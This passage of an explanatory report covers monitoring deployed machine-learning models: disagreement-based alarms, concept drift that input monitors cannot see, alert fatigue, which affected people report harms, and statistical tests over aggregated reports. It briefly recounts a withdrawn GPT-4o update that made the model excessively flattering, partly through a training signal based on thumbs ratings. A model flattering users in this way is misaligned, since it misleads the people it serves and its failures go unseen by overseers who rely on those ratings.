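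In one experiment, they added white bars to the images, mostly those showing fluid around the lungs, so the model learned to use the bars as a clue. They then tested it on sets of images in which the clue was increasingly misleading. All the estimates of its performance fell as the model got worse, but they remained too high.

All the methods also struggled when the share of sick patients changed. Calibration depends on how common the disease is. In the original test images, 38% of patients had fluid around the lungs. Suppose a model calibrated for those patients gives an image a score of 0.6. In a clinic where only 5% of patients have the condition, but sick and healthy lungs look the same as before, the right probability for that image would be about 11% by Bayes' rule. The model would still output 0.6, so averaging its scores would greatly overestimate its precision.

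It is unclear how far better calibration can solve this. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) also states that existing confidence-based methods generalise poorly when one class is rare, and proposes calibrating each class separately. Flühmann and colleagues tried a version of this in preliminary experiments and found no conclusive improvement. *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2025) addresses the case where the mix of inputs changes but the link between inputs and outcomes stays the same. A deployer without outcomes can't verify that it is in that situation.

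### Disagreement between models

Another approach is to compare the predictions of different models that fit the same training data about equally well. These models will mostly agree about patients similar to those in the data, but may disagree about unfamiliar ones. If disagreement rises after launch, the deployed model may be making predictions for which the training data provide little basis.

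D3M, short for Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring, turns this idea into an alarm. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, presented it at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. It has three steps:

1. **Train.** The developer trains a neural network whose last layer learns a range of plausible settings instead of a single one. The average over this range gives the model's official predictions. Drawing settings from the range at random gives alternative predictions.
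2. **Calibrate.** The developer takes a batch of cases from the original population that the model hasn't trained on, and draws 5,000 alternative sets of predictions for it. For each set, the software counts how many cases differ from the official predictions, and it records the highest disagreement rate. It does this for 1,000 batches, which shows how high the maximum normally gets.
3. **Deploy.** The deployer computes the same maximum for a batch of new cases. If it is higher than, say, 90% of the recorded values, the alarm goes off.

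Suppose each batch has 200 patients, and in 90% of the calibration batches the most divergent set of predictions differs from the official ones for at most 26 patients. If it differs for 34 patients in this week's batch, the alarm goes off. The deployer needs neither the patients' outcomes nor the original training data, which may be confidential. But the method needs the special last layer, so a hospital that buys a finished model probably can't add D3M by itself.

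#### What the guarantees cover

Nguyen and colleagues prove their guarantees for an idealised version of D3M that handles yes-or-no predictions and searches every model that fits the training data well. The actual D3M replaces this search with random draws. The proofs also assume that the correct answer for any given input never changes, so they don't cover concept drift.

Under these assumptions, the false-alarm rate stays close to the chosen level, such as 10%, and any excess shrinks exponentially as the training set grows. The idealised version detects harmful shifts with high probability if the new batch is large enough, and worse shifts need fewer cases. This holds only if the maximum disagreement is higher on the new population than on the old one. A harmful shift may not raise the maximum, particularly if the original model was poor. The chance of an alarm is then roughly the false-alarm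 rate, however many cases the deployer collects.

More disagreement also doesn't necessarily mean more errors. Nguyen and colleagues define a harmful shift by disagreement, and give a condition under which more disagreement implies more errors. The disagreement rate must rise by at least twice the total variation distance between the old and new inputs, which is the largest difference in any event's probability between the two. But disagreement is itself such an event, so its rate can't rise by more than that distance, and no real shift can meet the condition. The experiments therefore have to show whether alarms correspond to errors.

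#### Results on hospital data

The main experiment used records of over 200,000 patients from seven hospitals. The model predicted whether a patient would die within 14 days, based on about 900 features. Nguyen and colleagues trained it on patients from before 2018 and then ran it on each half-year up to 2021. Its performance hardly changed, although the share of patients who died, usually between 3% and 4%, rose to 4.5% in the first half of 2020. D3M correctly raised few alarms, and fewer than the other methods tested.

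The D3M evaluation also included a case constructed to make the model perform worse. A model trained only on patients aged 18 to 52, of whom 0.8% died, was tested on groups containing more and more patients over 85, of whom 7.8% died. Its performance fell clearly, and D3M detected the change, as did every other method in the comparison, including those that only look for changes in the inputs. Because the shift was so large, this result is weak evidence of whether D3M would catch a subtle decline. The more useful result is that D3M raised no alarm when the population changed but the model still worked.

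On a smaller heart disease data set, D3M's detection rate with 50 patients averaged 69% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points, so some runs must have done much worse. With 200 patients it averaged 99%. These averages include only runs whose false-alarm rate on familiar patients was below 10%. This is fair because a hospital could make the same check before launch without waiting for outcomes. But Nguyen and colleagues chose the method's settings partly by how well they detected the shifts in the experiment. A hospital can't do this for a shift that hasn't happened yet, so its detection rate could be lower.

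### Why concept drift can be invisible

Suppose the large employer from the earlier examples closes, which raises the risk of default without changing anyone's recorded income or debts. The bank still receives the same mix of applications. The model computes its scores from them, so the mix of scores also stays the same.

Any monitor that uses only inputs and scores will behave exactly as it did before the closure. In symbols, the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes is P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X), and the monitor only sees cases drawn from P(X). If P(X) hasn't changed, neither has the distribution of anything that the monitor computes from those cases. Therefore:

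P(alarm | concept drift) = P(alarm | no drift)

A monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate will detect this drift 5% of the time, by chance. This applies to the stability index, confidence-based estimates, D3M and any future method that uses only inputs and scores. More data doesn't help, because the extra applications look the same as those from before the drift.

In practice, the inputs often change too. After the closure, some applicants would report lower incomes, and a monitor might detect this. The bank could also track local unemployment, which would reveal this change. Otherwise it needs information about outcomes, such as early missed payments, checks on a sample of cases, or a report from someone who knows that a decision was wrong. Fraud is an especially difficult case because, as Solozobov notes, fraudsters adapt their transactions to look like legitimate ones.

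#### An experiment with card transactions

Solozobov's 2026 study demonstrates the limit on a public data set of 590,540 online card transactions, 3.5% of them fraudulent. He trained a simple fraud model on the first 30 days and monitored the next five 30-day periods, using the distribution of scores, the distributions of 52 inputs, and the model's uncertainty. He then altered the data in three ways:

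| Change to the data | Periods in which the monitors detected it |
|---|---|
| Random noise added to three inputs, including the amount | 5 of 5 |
| Noise added to inputs, and some labels changed | 5 of 5 |
| Some frauds relabelled as legitimate, inputs untouched | 0 of 5 |

In the last version, the relabelling reduced the recorded fraud rate to 0.2% by the final period. The model's F1 score, which combines precision with the share of frauds it catches, fell almost to zero. The monitoring signals were identical to those from the unaltered data.

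The monitors' outputs had to be identical because their inputs and scores were the same. The result illustrates the mathematical limit but can't show how often real fraud changes in this way. Relabelling frauds also wasn't pure concept drift, because it changed the overall fraud rate as well as the link between inputs and outcomes.

The perfect detection of input shifts is less impressive than it looks. The noise was strong, reaching twice an input's normal standard deviation in the last period. More importantly, Solozobov counted a shift as detected if the combined monitoring score differed by more than 0.05 from the score for the same period without the alteration. A real bank has no unaltered copy of this month's transactions to compare with, so it would have to separate the shift from ordinary changes over time. The study also covers just one data set and a deliberately simple model,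 which had an F1 score of only 0.13 before the alterations.

### Harmless shifts and ignored alerts

A shift can be harmless if the model is equally accurate for the old and new mix of applicants, or if it gives little weight to the input that changed. A monitor that reacts to every shift will therefore send many alerts about a model that is working well.

Repeated testing adds false alarms even when nothing has changed. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, repeated every week, has about a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year if the weeks are independent. A team that tests 52 inputs separately can expect two or three false alarms each time it runs the tests. *Monitoring Machine Learning Models* (2023) found in simulations that a scheme without a correction for repeated testing greatly exceeded its nominal 5% rate, while corrected versions stayed close to it. These corrections limit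 false alarms caused by chance, but they don't prevent alerts about real but harmless shifts.

When harmful shifts are rare, most alarms from even a fairly good monitor can be false. Suppose the model has a serious problem in one week out of 50, and the monitor detects 90% of problems but also raises a false alarm in 10% of the weeks without one. Over 50 weeks it produces on average 0.9 correct alarms and 4.9 false ones, so only about one alarm in six is correct. Staff who investigate the first few and find nothing may understandably stop looking. Making the monitor less sensitive would reduce the false alarms, but it would also detect some real problems later or miss them entirely.

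Solozobov warns that false alarms erode trust and can lead to unnecessary retraining. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that users choose the batch size partly by how much alert fatigue they can tolerate, since small batches give faster but noisier warnings. Neither study measured how staff responded to alerts, so we can't tell from them how many false alarms a team will tolerate before it misses a real alarm.

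## Which affected people report a bad outcome, and which stay silent?

An applicant whose fortnightly pay a bank mistook for her monthly income knows what she really earns, which tests on inputs and scores cannot reveal. Her knowledge helps the bank only if she reports the problem. To do that, she has to know that someone made a decision about her, suspect that it was wrong, know where to report it, have the time and energy to do so, and expect some result.

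### From harm to report

Suppose a model wrongs 1,000 people. The probability for each condition in the table is invented and applies only to people who have met all the conditions above it.

| Condition | Share who meet it | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Knows that there was a decision | 80% | 800 |
| Suspects that it was wrong | 30% | 240 |
| Knows where to report it | 50% | 120 |
| Can afford the effort | 50% | 60 |
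| Expects a result | 40% | 24 |

Of 1,000 people, 24 report (2.4%) and 976 stay silent. Removing one obstacle makes little difference. If reporting took no effort, reports would double to 48, but 952 people would still stay silent.

Small differences between groups also compound. Suppose the model's errors harm another 1,000 people, who speak little English and are a fifth less likely to meet each of the five conditions. Their reporting rate is 0.8⁵, or about a third, of the first group's, so they send 8 reports instead of 24. Anyone comparing the complaint counts might conclude that the model's errors harm this group only a third as often.

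Some decisions have no effect that the affected person would notice. A refused applicant gets a letter, but a patient whom a hospital model wrongly scores as low-risk may simply not get a phone call.

People often need a comparison to suspect an error. One technology entrepreneur became suspicious of the Apple Card because his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although she had the higher credit score and they filed joint tax returns. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) lists the case among faults and suspected faults that users noticed, but doesn't establish whether a machine-learning model set the limits. The couple's comparison didn't prove an error, and most refused applicants can't make one like it.

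In a 2022 study by DeVos and colleagues, *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, participants who were looking for faults wondered whether some of the behaviour they saw counted as harm, especially when they didn't know what other people had experienced. This account of the study comes from Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), who propose collecting people's reports about a system over time and analysing them together in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*.

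People who use generative AI can notice mistakes more easily than a refused credit applicant, who cannot look up what her score should have been, because they can see the output and often check it. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed a representative sample of 1,503 people in the United States. Awareness of mistakes was high, and many respondents said they checked outputs, for instance against other online sources.

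Someone who suspects an error may not find the right place to report it. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration with eBay, inspected 40 popular products with generative-AI features and found that eight had no way to give feedback on those features. In others, the feedback option was hidden in a menu or behind a long press on the screen, and some offered it on the web but not on a phone.

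The researchers also tested a prototype feedback tool with 13 eBay users. When a problem seemed serious, some ignored the thumbs-up and thumbs-down icons and looked for a reporting option or customer support, especially if they thought the thumbs only counted votes. In existing products, the lists of problems always covered output quality but only sometimes covered harm, bias or offensive content, so the most serious problems may be the hardest to report.

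Some of the participants doubted that anyone at the company would read their feedback or fix the problem. A bad first experience could make such doubts worse. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studied logs from a popular Chinese AI assistant, including a sample of 2,000 complaints that users typed into the chat. More than 83% of the conversations ended immediately after a poor reply to the complaint.

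### Harm that silences the person

Harm can also leave people unable to recognise or report it. The Human Line Project, a support group, used an online form to collect accounts of mental-health harm that people linked to chatbots. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 accounts from August 2025 to February 2026. The affected people wrote 95, and others, mostly relatives and partners, wrote 90.

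The clinicians who coded the accounts looked for loss of insight, which means people don't recognise that something is wrong with their own thinking. They recorded it in 60% of the second-hand accounts but only 22% of the first-hand ones. All four accounts that described a death by suicide were second-hand.

These accounts are self-selected and unverified, so they can't show how common such harm is or whether the chatbots caused it. The gap could also be partly because relatives write about more severe or more obvious cases, as Morrin and colleagues acknowledge. But a feedback button that only the chatbot's user could press would have excluded the relatives and partners.

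### Errors in a person's favour

People have little reason to report errors that help them, so complaints can fall while a model gets worse. Suppose a lender wrongly refuses 400 good applicants a month and approves 300 people who will default. If 2.4% of those wrongly refused complain, the lender gets about 10 justified complaints a month. A fault then makes the model underestimate everyone's risk, so the lender wrongly refuses 100 people a month but approves 900 who will default. Monthly errors rise from 700 to 1,000, while justified complaints fall from about 10 to about 2.

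Users of chat assistants may be satisfied with an answer that is plausible but subtly incorrect, as Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) warn in *Reading Between the Lines*, a study of a coding assistant at Google.

Flattery is an extreme case of a failure that users may not report. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, because it had made the model excessively flattering. Frik and colleagues recount that OpenAI identified a new training signal, based partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, as a contributing factor. A team relying on the same ratings to detect the problem could easily have missed it.

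### What users find that tests miss

Reports are still valuable, because users notice problems that developers didn't think to test for. Shen and colleagues collected 15 cases in which people found or investigated apparently harmful behaviour in software they used every day. In one, Twitter users suspected that the site's photo-cropping software, which used neural networks, favoured white faces over Black ones. They posted test images and built on one another's results. Twitter said it had tested the software for bias before using it.

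Months of testing can still miss obvious faults. One team worked on gender and racial bias in image-captioning software, and learned only after release that the software labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches". Some faults appear only in particular languages or situations, and testers would find them only if they thought to try those cases. For example, a computer engineer noticed that Google Translate turned the Persian word for "condolences" into "congratulations" in messages addressed to people from certain countries, such as Lebanon.

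The 15 cases are weaker evidence about who reports bad outcomes. Shen and colleagues started with well-known examples and searched the news and social media for more, so they couldn't include a fault that one person noticed and nobody publicised. People who worked in research or technology started the investigation in nine of the cases. People such as small-business owners on the review site Yelp started others, so technical expertise isn't essential. But we can't tell from these cases how many similar complaints had no effect.

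Earlier research, summarised in *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023), suggests that users also draw heavily on their personal experience of social biases when deciding how to look for faults. A large group of volunteers with similar backgrounds may therefore find the same few faults many times and miss others.

### Doctors' feedback on AI note-taking software

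Doctors in one US hospital system reported problems unevenly, even though the feedback box was inside the software they already used. They could choose to use an Abridge product that drafts a clinical note from the conversation at an appointment, and could type comments on each note in the app. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 50,123 appointments with 470 physicians between June 2024 and October 2025.

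Only 467 appointments (0.93%) had written feedback. It came from 55 of the 470 physicians, one of whom wrote 151 entries, almost a third of the total.

The researchers set aside 77 entries that weren't about safety and used software to group the remaining 390 by topic. The largest group, with 72 entries, was medication errors, such as misspelled drug names and wrong doses. Those entries made up 18.5% of the safety-related feedback and correspond to about 0.14% of appointments.

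Another 17.2% concerned sleep medicine, apparently because one sleep specialist wrote a lot of feedback. Limiting each physician to ten entries didn't remove the topic. A developer who ranked problems by number of comments might put sleep medicine near the top and overlook a specialty whose doctors never comment.

These reports came from operators rather than patients because the feedback box was in the doctor's app. Doctors can compare the draft with the conversation they took part in. Patients were also there, and may know better than their doctors which pills they actually take.

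Dai, Huang and colleagues point out that a doctor may fix an error without reporting it, so silence also didn't mean that a note was correct. The same number of reports could therefore reflect very different error rates. Suppose each of the 390 entries described a real error in a different note. Doctors then reported 78% of the notes with such errors if 1% of all notes had one, but only 8% if 10% did.

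A separate survey received answers from 279 physicians, most of whom used other companies' products. Some described invented diagnoses and missing information in the notes, while others praised the notes' accuracy. Asking people directly can uncover experiences they would never have reported on their own, though survey respondents are also self-selected.

### Estimating the reporting rate from repeat reports

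To estimate the number of errors from the number of reports, a deployer needs the reporting rate. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) presents a way to estimate this rate without knowing about the unreported problems, provided that several people can see each problem. The study used public requests about street trees in New York City, which did not involve a machine-learning model.

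If a neighbourhood sends few reports, it may have few dangerous trees, or its residents may rarely report them. Repeat reports can separate these explanations. The first report establishes that the problem exists, and analysts then count how many more reports arrive before, say, an inspector visits. The basic estimate is:

Reporting rate = further reports ÷ total time under observation

Here are two invented neighbourhoods, each with 20 reported hazards that stayed open for a combined 100 days after the first report:

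| | Riverside | Hillside |
|---|---|---|
| Reported hazards | 20 | 20 |
| Further reports | 20 | 5 |
| Reports per hazard per day | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Average wait for a first report | 5 days | 20 days |
| Chance of a report within 10 days | 86% | 39% |
| Estimated hazards, including unreported ones | 23 | 51 |

The average wait is 1 divided by the rate, and the chance of at least one report in *T* days is 1 − e^(−rate × *T*). The last row assumes that an unreported hazard disappears after ten days, perhaps because a neighbour clears it away. Although the neighbourhoods reported the same number of hazards, Hillside had more than twice as many.

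The first report doesn't count towards the rate, because every hazard in the records has one by definition. The stopping point also matters, because analysts who stopped just before the second report would always count zero further reports, however often people normally made them.

*Scaling the Queue* (2026), which adapts the method to correct New York complaint counts, gives a formula that gets the calculation backwards. It sets the chance of reporting equal to one minus the share of reports that are duplicates. In the example, half of Riverside's 40 reports are duplicates, compared with a fifth of Hillside's 25. The formula would therefore give Riverside a 50% chance of reporting and Hillside 80%, although Riverside's chance is actually higher.

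#### Who reported faster in New York

Liu and colleagues estimated that a hazardous tree in poor condition took an average of 2.2 days to be reported in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. A typical problem with roots, sewers or pavements took an average of 111 days in Manhattan and 221 days in Queens. After adjusting for the type of incident, the reporting rate in downtown Manhattan was three times the rate in Queens.

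Areas with higher incomes, more graduates and more white residents tended to have higher reporting rates, though each association was modest. For example, a one-standard-deviation increase in the white share of the population went with a 5.8% higher rate. Some demographic patterns differed in Chicago.

These rates are measured by place, so they can be higher where more people are around to notice a broken branch. Adjusting for population density hardly changed the other associations in New York, so crowding alone doesn't explain them.

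#### When the method works for model errors

The method needs several people who can encounter the same problem and report it independently. Liu and colleagues suggest software bugs as a possible use, but warn that the method doesn't easily handle private incidents, such as bedbugs in an apartment. A wrongly refused loan is similarly private, because the applicant may be the only person who knows about it. A second complaint from her doesn't show whether anyone else would have complained.

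A fault that affects many people offers a better chance of detection. The payroll error affected every applicant with fortnightly pay, so the bank could treat it as one incident and each of those applicants as a possible witness. The bank would first have to recognise that their complaints had the same cause, which the applicants couldn't know. The complaints would also have to be independent, and they could stop being independent as soon as one applicant posted about the error online.

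Even then, the estimate would measure how often reports about the fault arrived, not the share of harmed applicants who complained. Once the bank has diagnosed the fault, it can calculate that share more directly. If its records show that the fault caused 800 applicants to be refused and that 12 of them had complained, the reporting rate for that fault was 1.5%. The rate may be lower for faults that nobody has found, since a fault that prompts few complaints is harder to discover.

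### How channels differ

The choice of channel affects both who can report and what they can explain.

| Channel | Who can use it | Detail it can carry | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-down button | The person using the software | The exact output, time and model version | Often gives no reason |
| Online form | Anyone who finds it and can fill it in | A written account, categories and documents | May be hard to match to a decision |
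| Hotline | People who prefer to speak or lack internet access | Answers to follow-up questions | Depends on what staff write down |
| Advocate or support group | People who need help, or relatives acting for them | The history of a case and its effects | Reaches only people who know of the group |
| Social media | People willing to complain in public | Examples that others can see and test | Favours problems that attract attention |

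People rarely use the thumbs buttons. At Google, Nam and colleagues found that 372 professional developers who regularly used the coding assistant rated only about 0.6% of turns, in about 2% of conversations. In the Chinese logs, Hong and colleagues found 65 explicit dislikes in 40,000 conversations, or 0.16%.

Users also choose which exchanges to rate. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study that used ratings of Anthropic's Claude, warns that they may be more likely to rate unusually helpful or unusually bad ones. The share of negative ratings therefore doesn't reliably measure the share of bad answers.

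Users' follow-up messages can reveal more dissatisfaction than their ratings do. The 40,000 Chinese conversations contained 10,337 repeated questions and 4,773 rephrased ones. At Google, software that classified the mood of developers' messages found a positive or negative reaction in about 8% of turns, more than 13 times the share with a thumbs rating. Its labels matched human judgement in 75% of the cases researchers checked. But someone may rephrase a question because the original wording was unclear, and a frustrated user may have received a correct answer. A refused applicant also leaves no such signals, because they never type anything into the model.

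A written explanation makes a report much easier to investigate. In the eBay tests, most participants liked a short list of common problems, and several thought the company was more likely to use their feedback if they could also describe the problem in their own words. Participants disagreed about whether a thumbs icon referred to one output or to the whole feature. A form for loan applicants could ask which fact they think is wrong, and ask for the application number so that the bank can find the score and the data behind it.

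An outside organisation can give people more reason to expect an answer. Dai, Raji and colleagues explain that the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, for example, forwards complaints from the public to the financial company concerned, which has to respond. The complaint system isn't specific to automated decisions, and a company can respond without looking for other people with the same problem.

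Complaints on social media can draw a quick response when many people recognise the problem. Complaints about the flattering version of ChatGPT spread widely on Twitter. The examples were often funny or alarming, and users could easily produce their own. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week after its release.

Around the same time, people on Reddit described relatives and partners who had developed spiritual delusions after long conversations with ChatGPT. Some of these cases had been going on for weeks, so the April update couldn't fully explain them. Journalists reported the stories, but Dai, Raji and colleagues found no comparable public response from OpenAI. They suggest that the problem was harder to fix, and that the pattern was harder to see in long personal stories on Reddit than in thousands of similar posts on Twitter.

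## How can separate reports be combined into evidence that the model is failing?

If one applicant tells the bank that it has the wrong income for her, someone may have made a typing error. If 40 applicants complain about their recorded income in one month, and most of them have the same payroll supplier, the fault is probably in the supplier's data. The bank will see this pattern only if someone analyses the complaints together.

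Dai, Raji and colleagues call this approach aggregated individual reporting and define it by three parts:

1. Affected people report specific experiences with one particular system.
2. An organisation analyses the reports together, over time, to judge how the system behaves.
3. Some results lead to action, such as an investigation or a return to an earlier version of the model.

They know of no widely used public scheme of this kind for AI. AI incident databases mostly collect news stories about many systems, so they contain too little about any one system to describe its behaviour.

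The organisation could be the developer, the deployer or an outsider. A developer can fix the model and knows when it last changed, but can also ignore the results. An outsider knows little beyond the reports, but can take its findings to journalists or a court. In 2020 and 2021, for example, the Mozilla Foundation used a browser extension to collect reports of YouTube videos that people regretted watching. It found that YouTube's algorithm had recommended a disproportionate share of these videos, and that people who didn't speak English were worst affected.

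The organiser must also decide which events people should report, what information to ask for, who must or may report, and who receives the results, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) explains. These choices limit the later analysis. For instance, the bank can't connect complaints to a payroll supplier unless it can match each complaint to an application.

### A database for patterns and a database for complaints

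The US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) is meant to find patterns in reports of health problems that follow vaccination. Patients can submit reports, and manufacturers and health professionals are required to. No one has to show that the vaccine caused a particular patient's problem. Analysts look for problems that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine, then investigate them.

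The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) complaint system described earlier exists mainly to resolve individual complaints, and Dai, Raji and colleagues know of no enforcement action or law that resulted from analysing the complaints together. But the Bureau says it also uses its analysis of complaints for supervision, enforcement and rule-writing (*How we share complaint data*), and it calls complaints essential to how it sets priorities (*Your voices help drive our work*). Academic researchers have found worrying trends by analysing CFPB complaints in aggregate. The two databases therefore differ more in emphasis than in what their data could support.

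### Groups that report more than their share

A simple way to look for a pattern is to compare a group's share of the reports with its share of the population. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, turn this comparison into a statistical test. They flag a group G if

share of reports from G > β × share of the population in G

where β is a number above 1 that the analyst chooses.

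Suppose the bank gets income data from ten payroll suppliers, and one of them, Supplier A, covers 20% of applicants. If those applicants send 35% of the reports, they are over-represented by a factor of 35/20 = 1.75.

They may have suffered more errors, or they may just complain more. To separate these explanations, Dai, Gradu and colleagues define the report-to-incidence ratio, which is the number of reports divided by the number of people harmed. (The reports can include false ones.) By Bayes' rule, a group's over-representation equals its reporting rate divided by the average reporting rate. It follows that:

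relative risk = over-representation ÷ (group's report-to-incidence ratio ÷ average ratio)

Relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. If over-representation is at least β, and the group's report-to-incidence ratio is at most *b* times the average, the relative risk is at least β/*b*. With β = 1.75 and *b* = 1.25, the relative risk is at least 1.4. So if no group over-reports by more than 25%, applicants with Supplier A are at least 40% more likely than average to suffer harm.

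For example, suppose the bank wrongly refuses 500 of 10,000 applicants and receives 100 reports, or 0.2 per wrongful refusal. Supplier A's 2,000 applicants send 35 of these reports. If they send at most 0.25 per wrongful refusal, at least 35/0.25 = 140 of them were wrongly refused. That is 7% of the group, compared with 5% of all applicants. The bank doesn't need to know how many applicants it wrongly refused, because doubling the 500 would double both percentages and leave their ratio at 1.4.

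#### How many people suffered harm?

Dai, Gradu and colleagues also derive a minimum for the share of a group that suffered harm, but it depends heavily on assumptions about who reports. Suppose 1% of all applicants send a report, but 1.5% of the flagged group do. If 2% of harmed applicants in that group report and 1% of unharmed ones do, then half the group must have suffered harm. But if 20% of harmed applicants report instead of 2%, only 2.6% of the group suffered harm.

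One of the paper's formulas also overstates the minimum gap in harm between groups. Under the formula, if reporting habits are the same everywhere and nobody files false reports, the rate of harm in a flagged group exceeds the rate in some other group by at least β − 1, which is 50 percentage points at β = 1.5. The correct minimum is β − 1 times the average rate of harm. If 5% of applicants suffer harm, the gap at β = 1.5 is at least 2.5 points.

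#### Failures that affect everyone

The test compares groups, so it can miss a model that gets worse for everybody. If wrongful refusals double in every group, reports may double too, but each group's share of the reports stays the same. To detect this, the bank could track the number of reports per 1,000 decisions, much as vaccine monitors compare reports of a symptom with its historical frequency. This works only if people's willingness to report doesn't change.

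Groups don't have to be demographic. Dai, Gradu and colleagues suggest grouping patients by the batch of medicine they received, to find a badly made batch. A bank could similarly group applicants by the version of its model that scored them. If the bank randomly assigns 20% of applicants to a new version and they send 35% of the reports, differences in personality or background are unlikely to explain the excess. It might still arise because the new version's errors are easier to notice than the old version's.

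### Checking after every report

Supplier A's 35 reports out of 100 could partly be due to chance. An ordinary statistical test can account for chance if the analyst decides in advance to run it once, after 100 reports. But waiting for all 100 delays the alarm, and testing repeatedly along the way makes a false alarm more likely, as with the weekly tests described earlier. With normally distributed data, repeating a standard two-sided 5% test after each of 100 observations produces a false alarm about 37% of the time, and this probability approaches 100% if testing continues indefinitely.

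A sequential test keeps the total chance of a false alarm below a chosen limit, α, however many times the analyst looks. The simplest version in the paper, a sequential Z-test, counts the reports from each group and flags a group when its count reaches

*t*βμ + ½√(2.07 *t* ln(*k*(2 + log₂ *t*)² / α))

Here *t* is the number of reports so far, μ is the group's share of the population and *k* is the number of groups. The first term is the expected number of reports from the group if it is over-represented by exactly β. The second term allows for chance variation and for checking the count repeatedly.

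For Supplier A, with β = 1.2, ten groups and α = 10%, the first term after 100 reports is 24 and the margin is about 21.5. The group would need 46 reports to reach the threshold, but it has only 35. If its share stays at 35%, its count reaches the threshold after about 400 reports, when both are 140.

#### Betting against the hypothesis

The betting-style test usually needs fewer reports than this Z-test. The analyst starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and, before each report arrives, bets that it will come from Supplier A's group. After the report, the analyst updates the stake:

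new stake = old stake × (1 + λ(*x* − βμ))

Here *x* is 1 if the report came from the group and 0 if it didn't, and λ is the size of the bet, between 0 and 1. With βμ = 0.24 and λ = 0.5, a report from the group multiplies the stake by 1.38, and any other report multiplies it by 0.88.

If the group's true share of reports is 24%, the average multiplier is 0.24 × 1.38 + 0.76 × 0.88 = 1, so the bet is fair. With a smaller share, the analyst loses money on average. A gambler who starts with 1 and plays only fair or losing games has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 (Ville's inequality). Reaching 100 is therefore strong evidence that the group's share is above 24%, however often the analyst checked along the way.

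If the true share is 35%, the stake typically grows by about 3% per report and reaches 100 after about 155 reports. The actual test starts with λ = 0 and adjusts it based on earlier reports, so it would probably need somewhat more reports.

With ten suppliers, the analyst keeps ten separate stakes. Each has at most a 1% chance of wrongly reaching 100, so the chance that any of them does is at most 10%. In general, the threshold is *k*/α, the number of groups divided by the permitted chance of a false alarm. This Bonferroni correction often makes ordinary tests much less sensitive, but it reduces sensitivity less here because the stake grows exponentially. In the example, testing one supplier would take about 78 reports, testing ten would take 155, and testing a hundred would take 233.

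Group size matters more. A supplier with 1% of applicants and 1.75% of reports is just as over-represented as Supplier A, but with the same bet the analyst would need about 4,100 reports to flag it. A failing model may therefore harm a small group for a long time before the test detects the failure.

A higher β also requires more reports, but a flag at a low β may be weak evidence of harm. For example, if one group can over-report by 25%, a flag at β = 1.2 guarantees only a relative risk of at least 1.2/1.25 = 0.96, which is no evidence of extra harm. Dai, Gradu and colleagues recommend starting with a low β and then testing the same reports at higher values, which doesn't increase the chance of a false alarm with these tests.

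### Young men and the COVID-19 vaccine

Early in the COVID-19 vaccination campaign, doctors noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, among vaccinated people. Later analysis of VAERS reports showed that the extra risk was concentrated in young men. Dai, Gradu and colleagues used these reports to check how soon their tests would have identified that group.

They used only VAERS reports that mentioned myocarditis after a COVID-19 vaccine, in the order in which they had arrived. They divided people by age and sex into 29 groups and allowed a 10% chance of any false flag. They chose β = 2 on the assumption that no group files false reports at more than twice the overall reporting rate. All three tests flagged men aged 18 to 29 first. The dates are in 2021:

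| Test | Men aged 18–29 | Boys aged 12–17 |
|---|---|---|
| Z-test, approximate | 34 reports (22 February) | 256 reports (10 May) |
| Betting-style test | 61 reports (23 March) | 241 reports (8 May) |
| Z-test, exact | 69 reports (28 March) | 530 reports (30 May) |

The approximate Z-test uses a smaller margin for chance, and its guarantee holds only when there are many reports. The tests flagged the boys later, partly because regulators didn't authorise a vaccine for ages 12 to 15 until May. Even at β = 3, the tests flagged the young men after 70 to 111 reports.

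The speed is impressive, but the researchers already knew which symptom to look for. An analyst in early 2021 would first have needed a reason to pick myocarditis from all the reported problems, though the doctors' case reports could have provided one. Young men also get myocarditis more often than other people even without a vaccine. The test compared young men's share of the reports with their share of vaccinated people, so a flag alone couldn't show that the vaccine was responsible.

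The result also depended on the order of the reports. When the researchers shuffled them 100 times, the approximate Z-test flagged a group within the first 100 reports in every shuffle, the betting-style test in about 80, and the exact Z-test in about 20. Correcting for 29 groups caused only a small delay.

### Refused mortgages

The second experiment is closer to the bank's problem. Journalists at The Markup had found that in 2019 US lenders refused mortgages at different rates for different racial groups, even after accounting for applicants' finances. Dai, Gradu and colleagues asked whether complaints from refused applicants could have revealed this. They used data from three of the largest lenders and defined 115 groups by race, sex and age. The experiment didn't establish whether machine-learning models had influenced the decisions.

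The researchers counted a refusal as harmful if the applicant had a healthy ratio of debt to income. Such a refusal could still be correct if the lender had another reason, such as a poor repayment history. There were no actual reports, so the researchers simulated them in three ways. In the first, the share of refused applicants who reported fell from 90% of those with healthy debt ratios to 10% of those with the worst ratios. In the second, everyone reported. The third reversed the first, so people with the worst ratios were the most likely to report.

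The table shows the betting-style test's average results over 100 random orderings of the reports. "Risk" is the true relative risk of the first group the test flagged.

| Who reports most | Reports needed at β = 1.2 | Risk | Reports needed at β = 1.8 | Risk |
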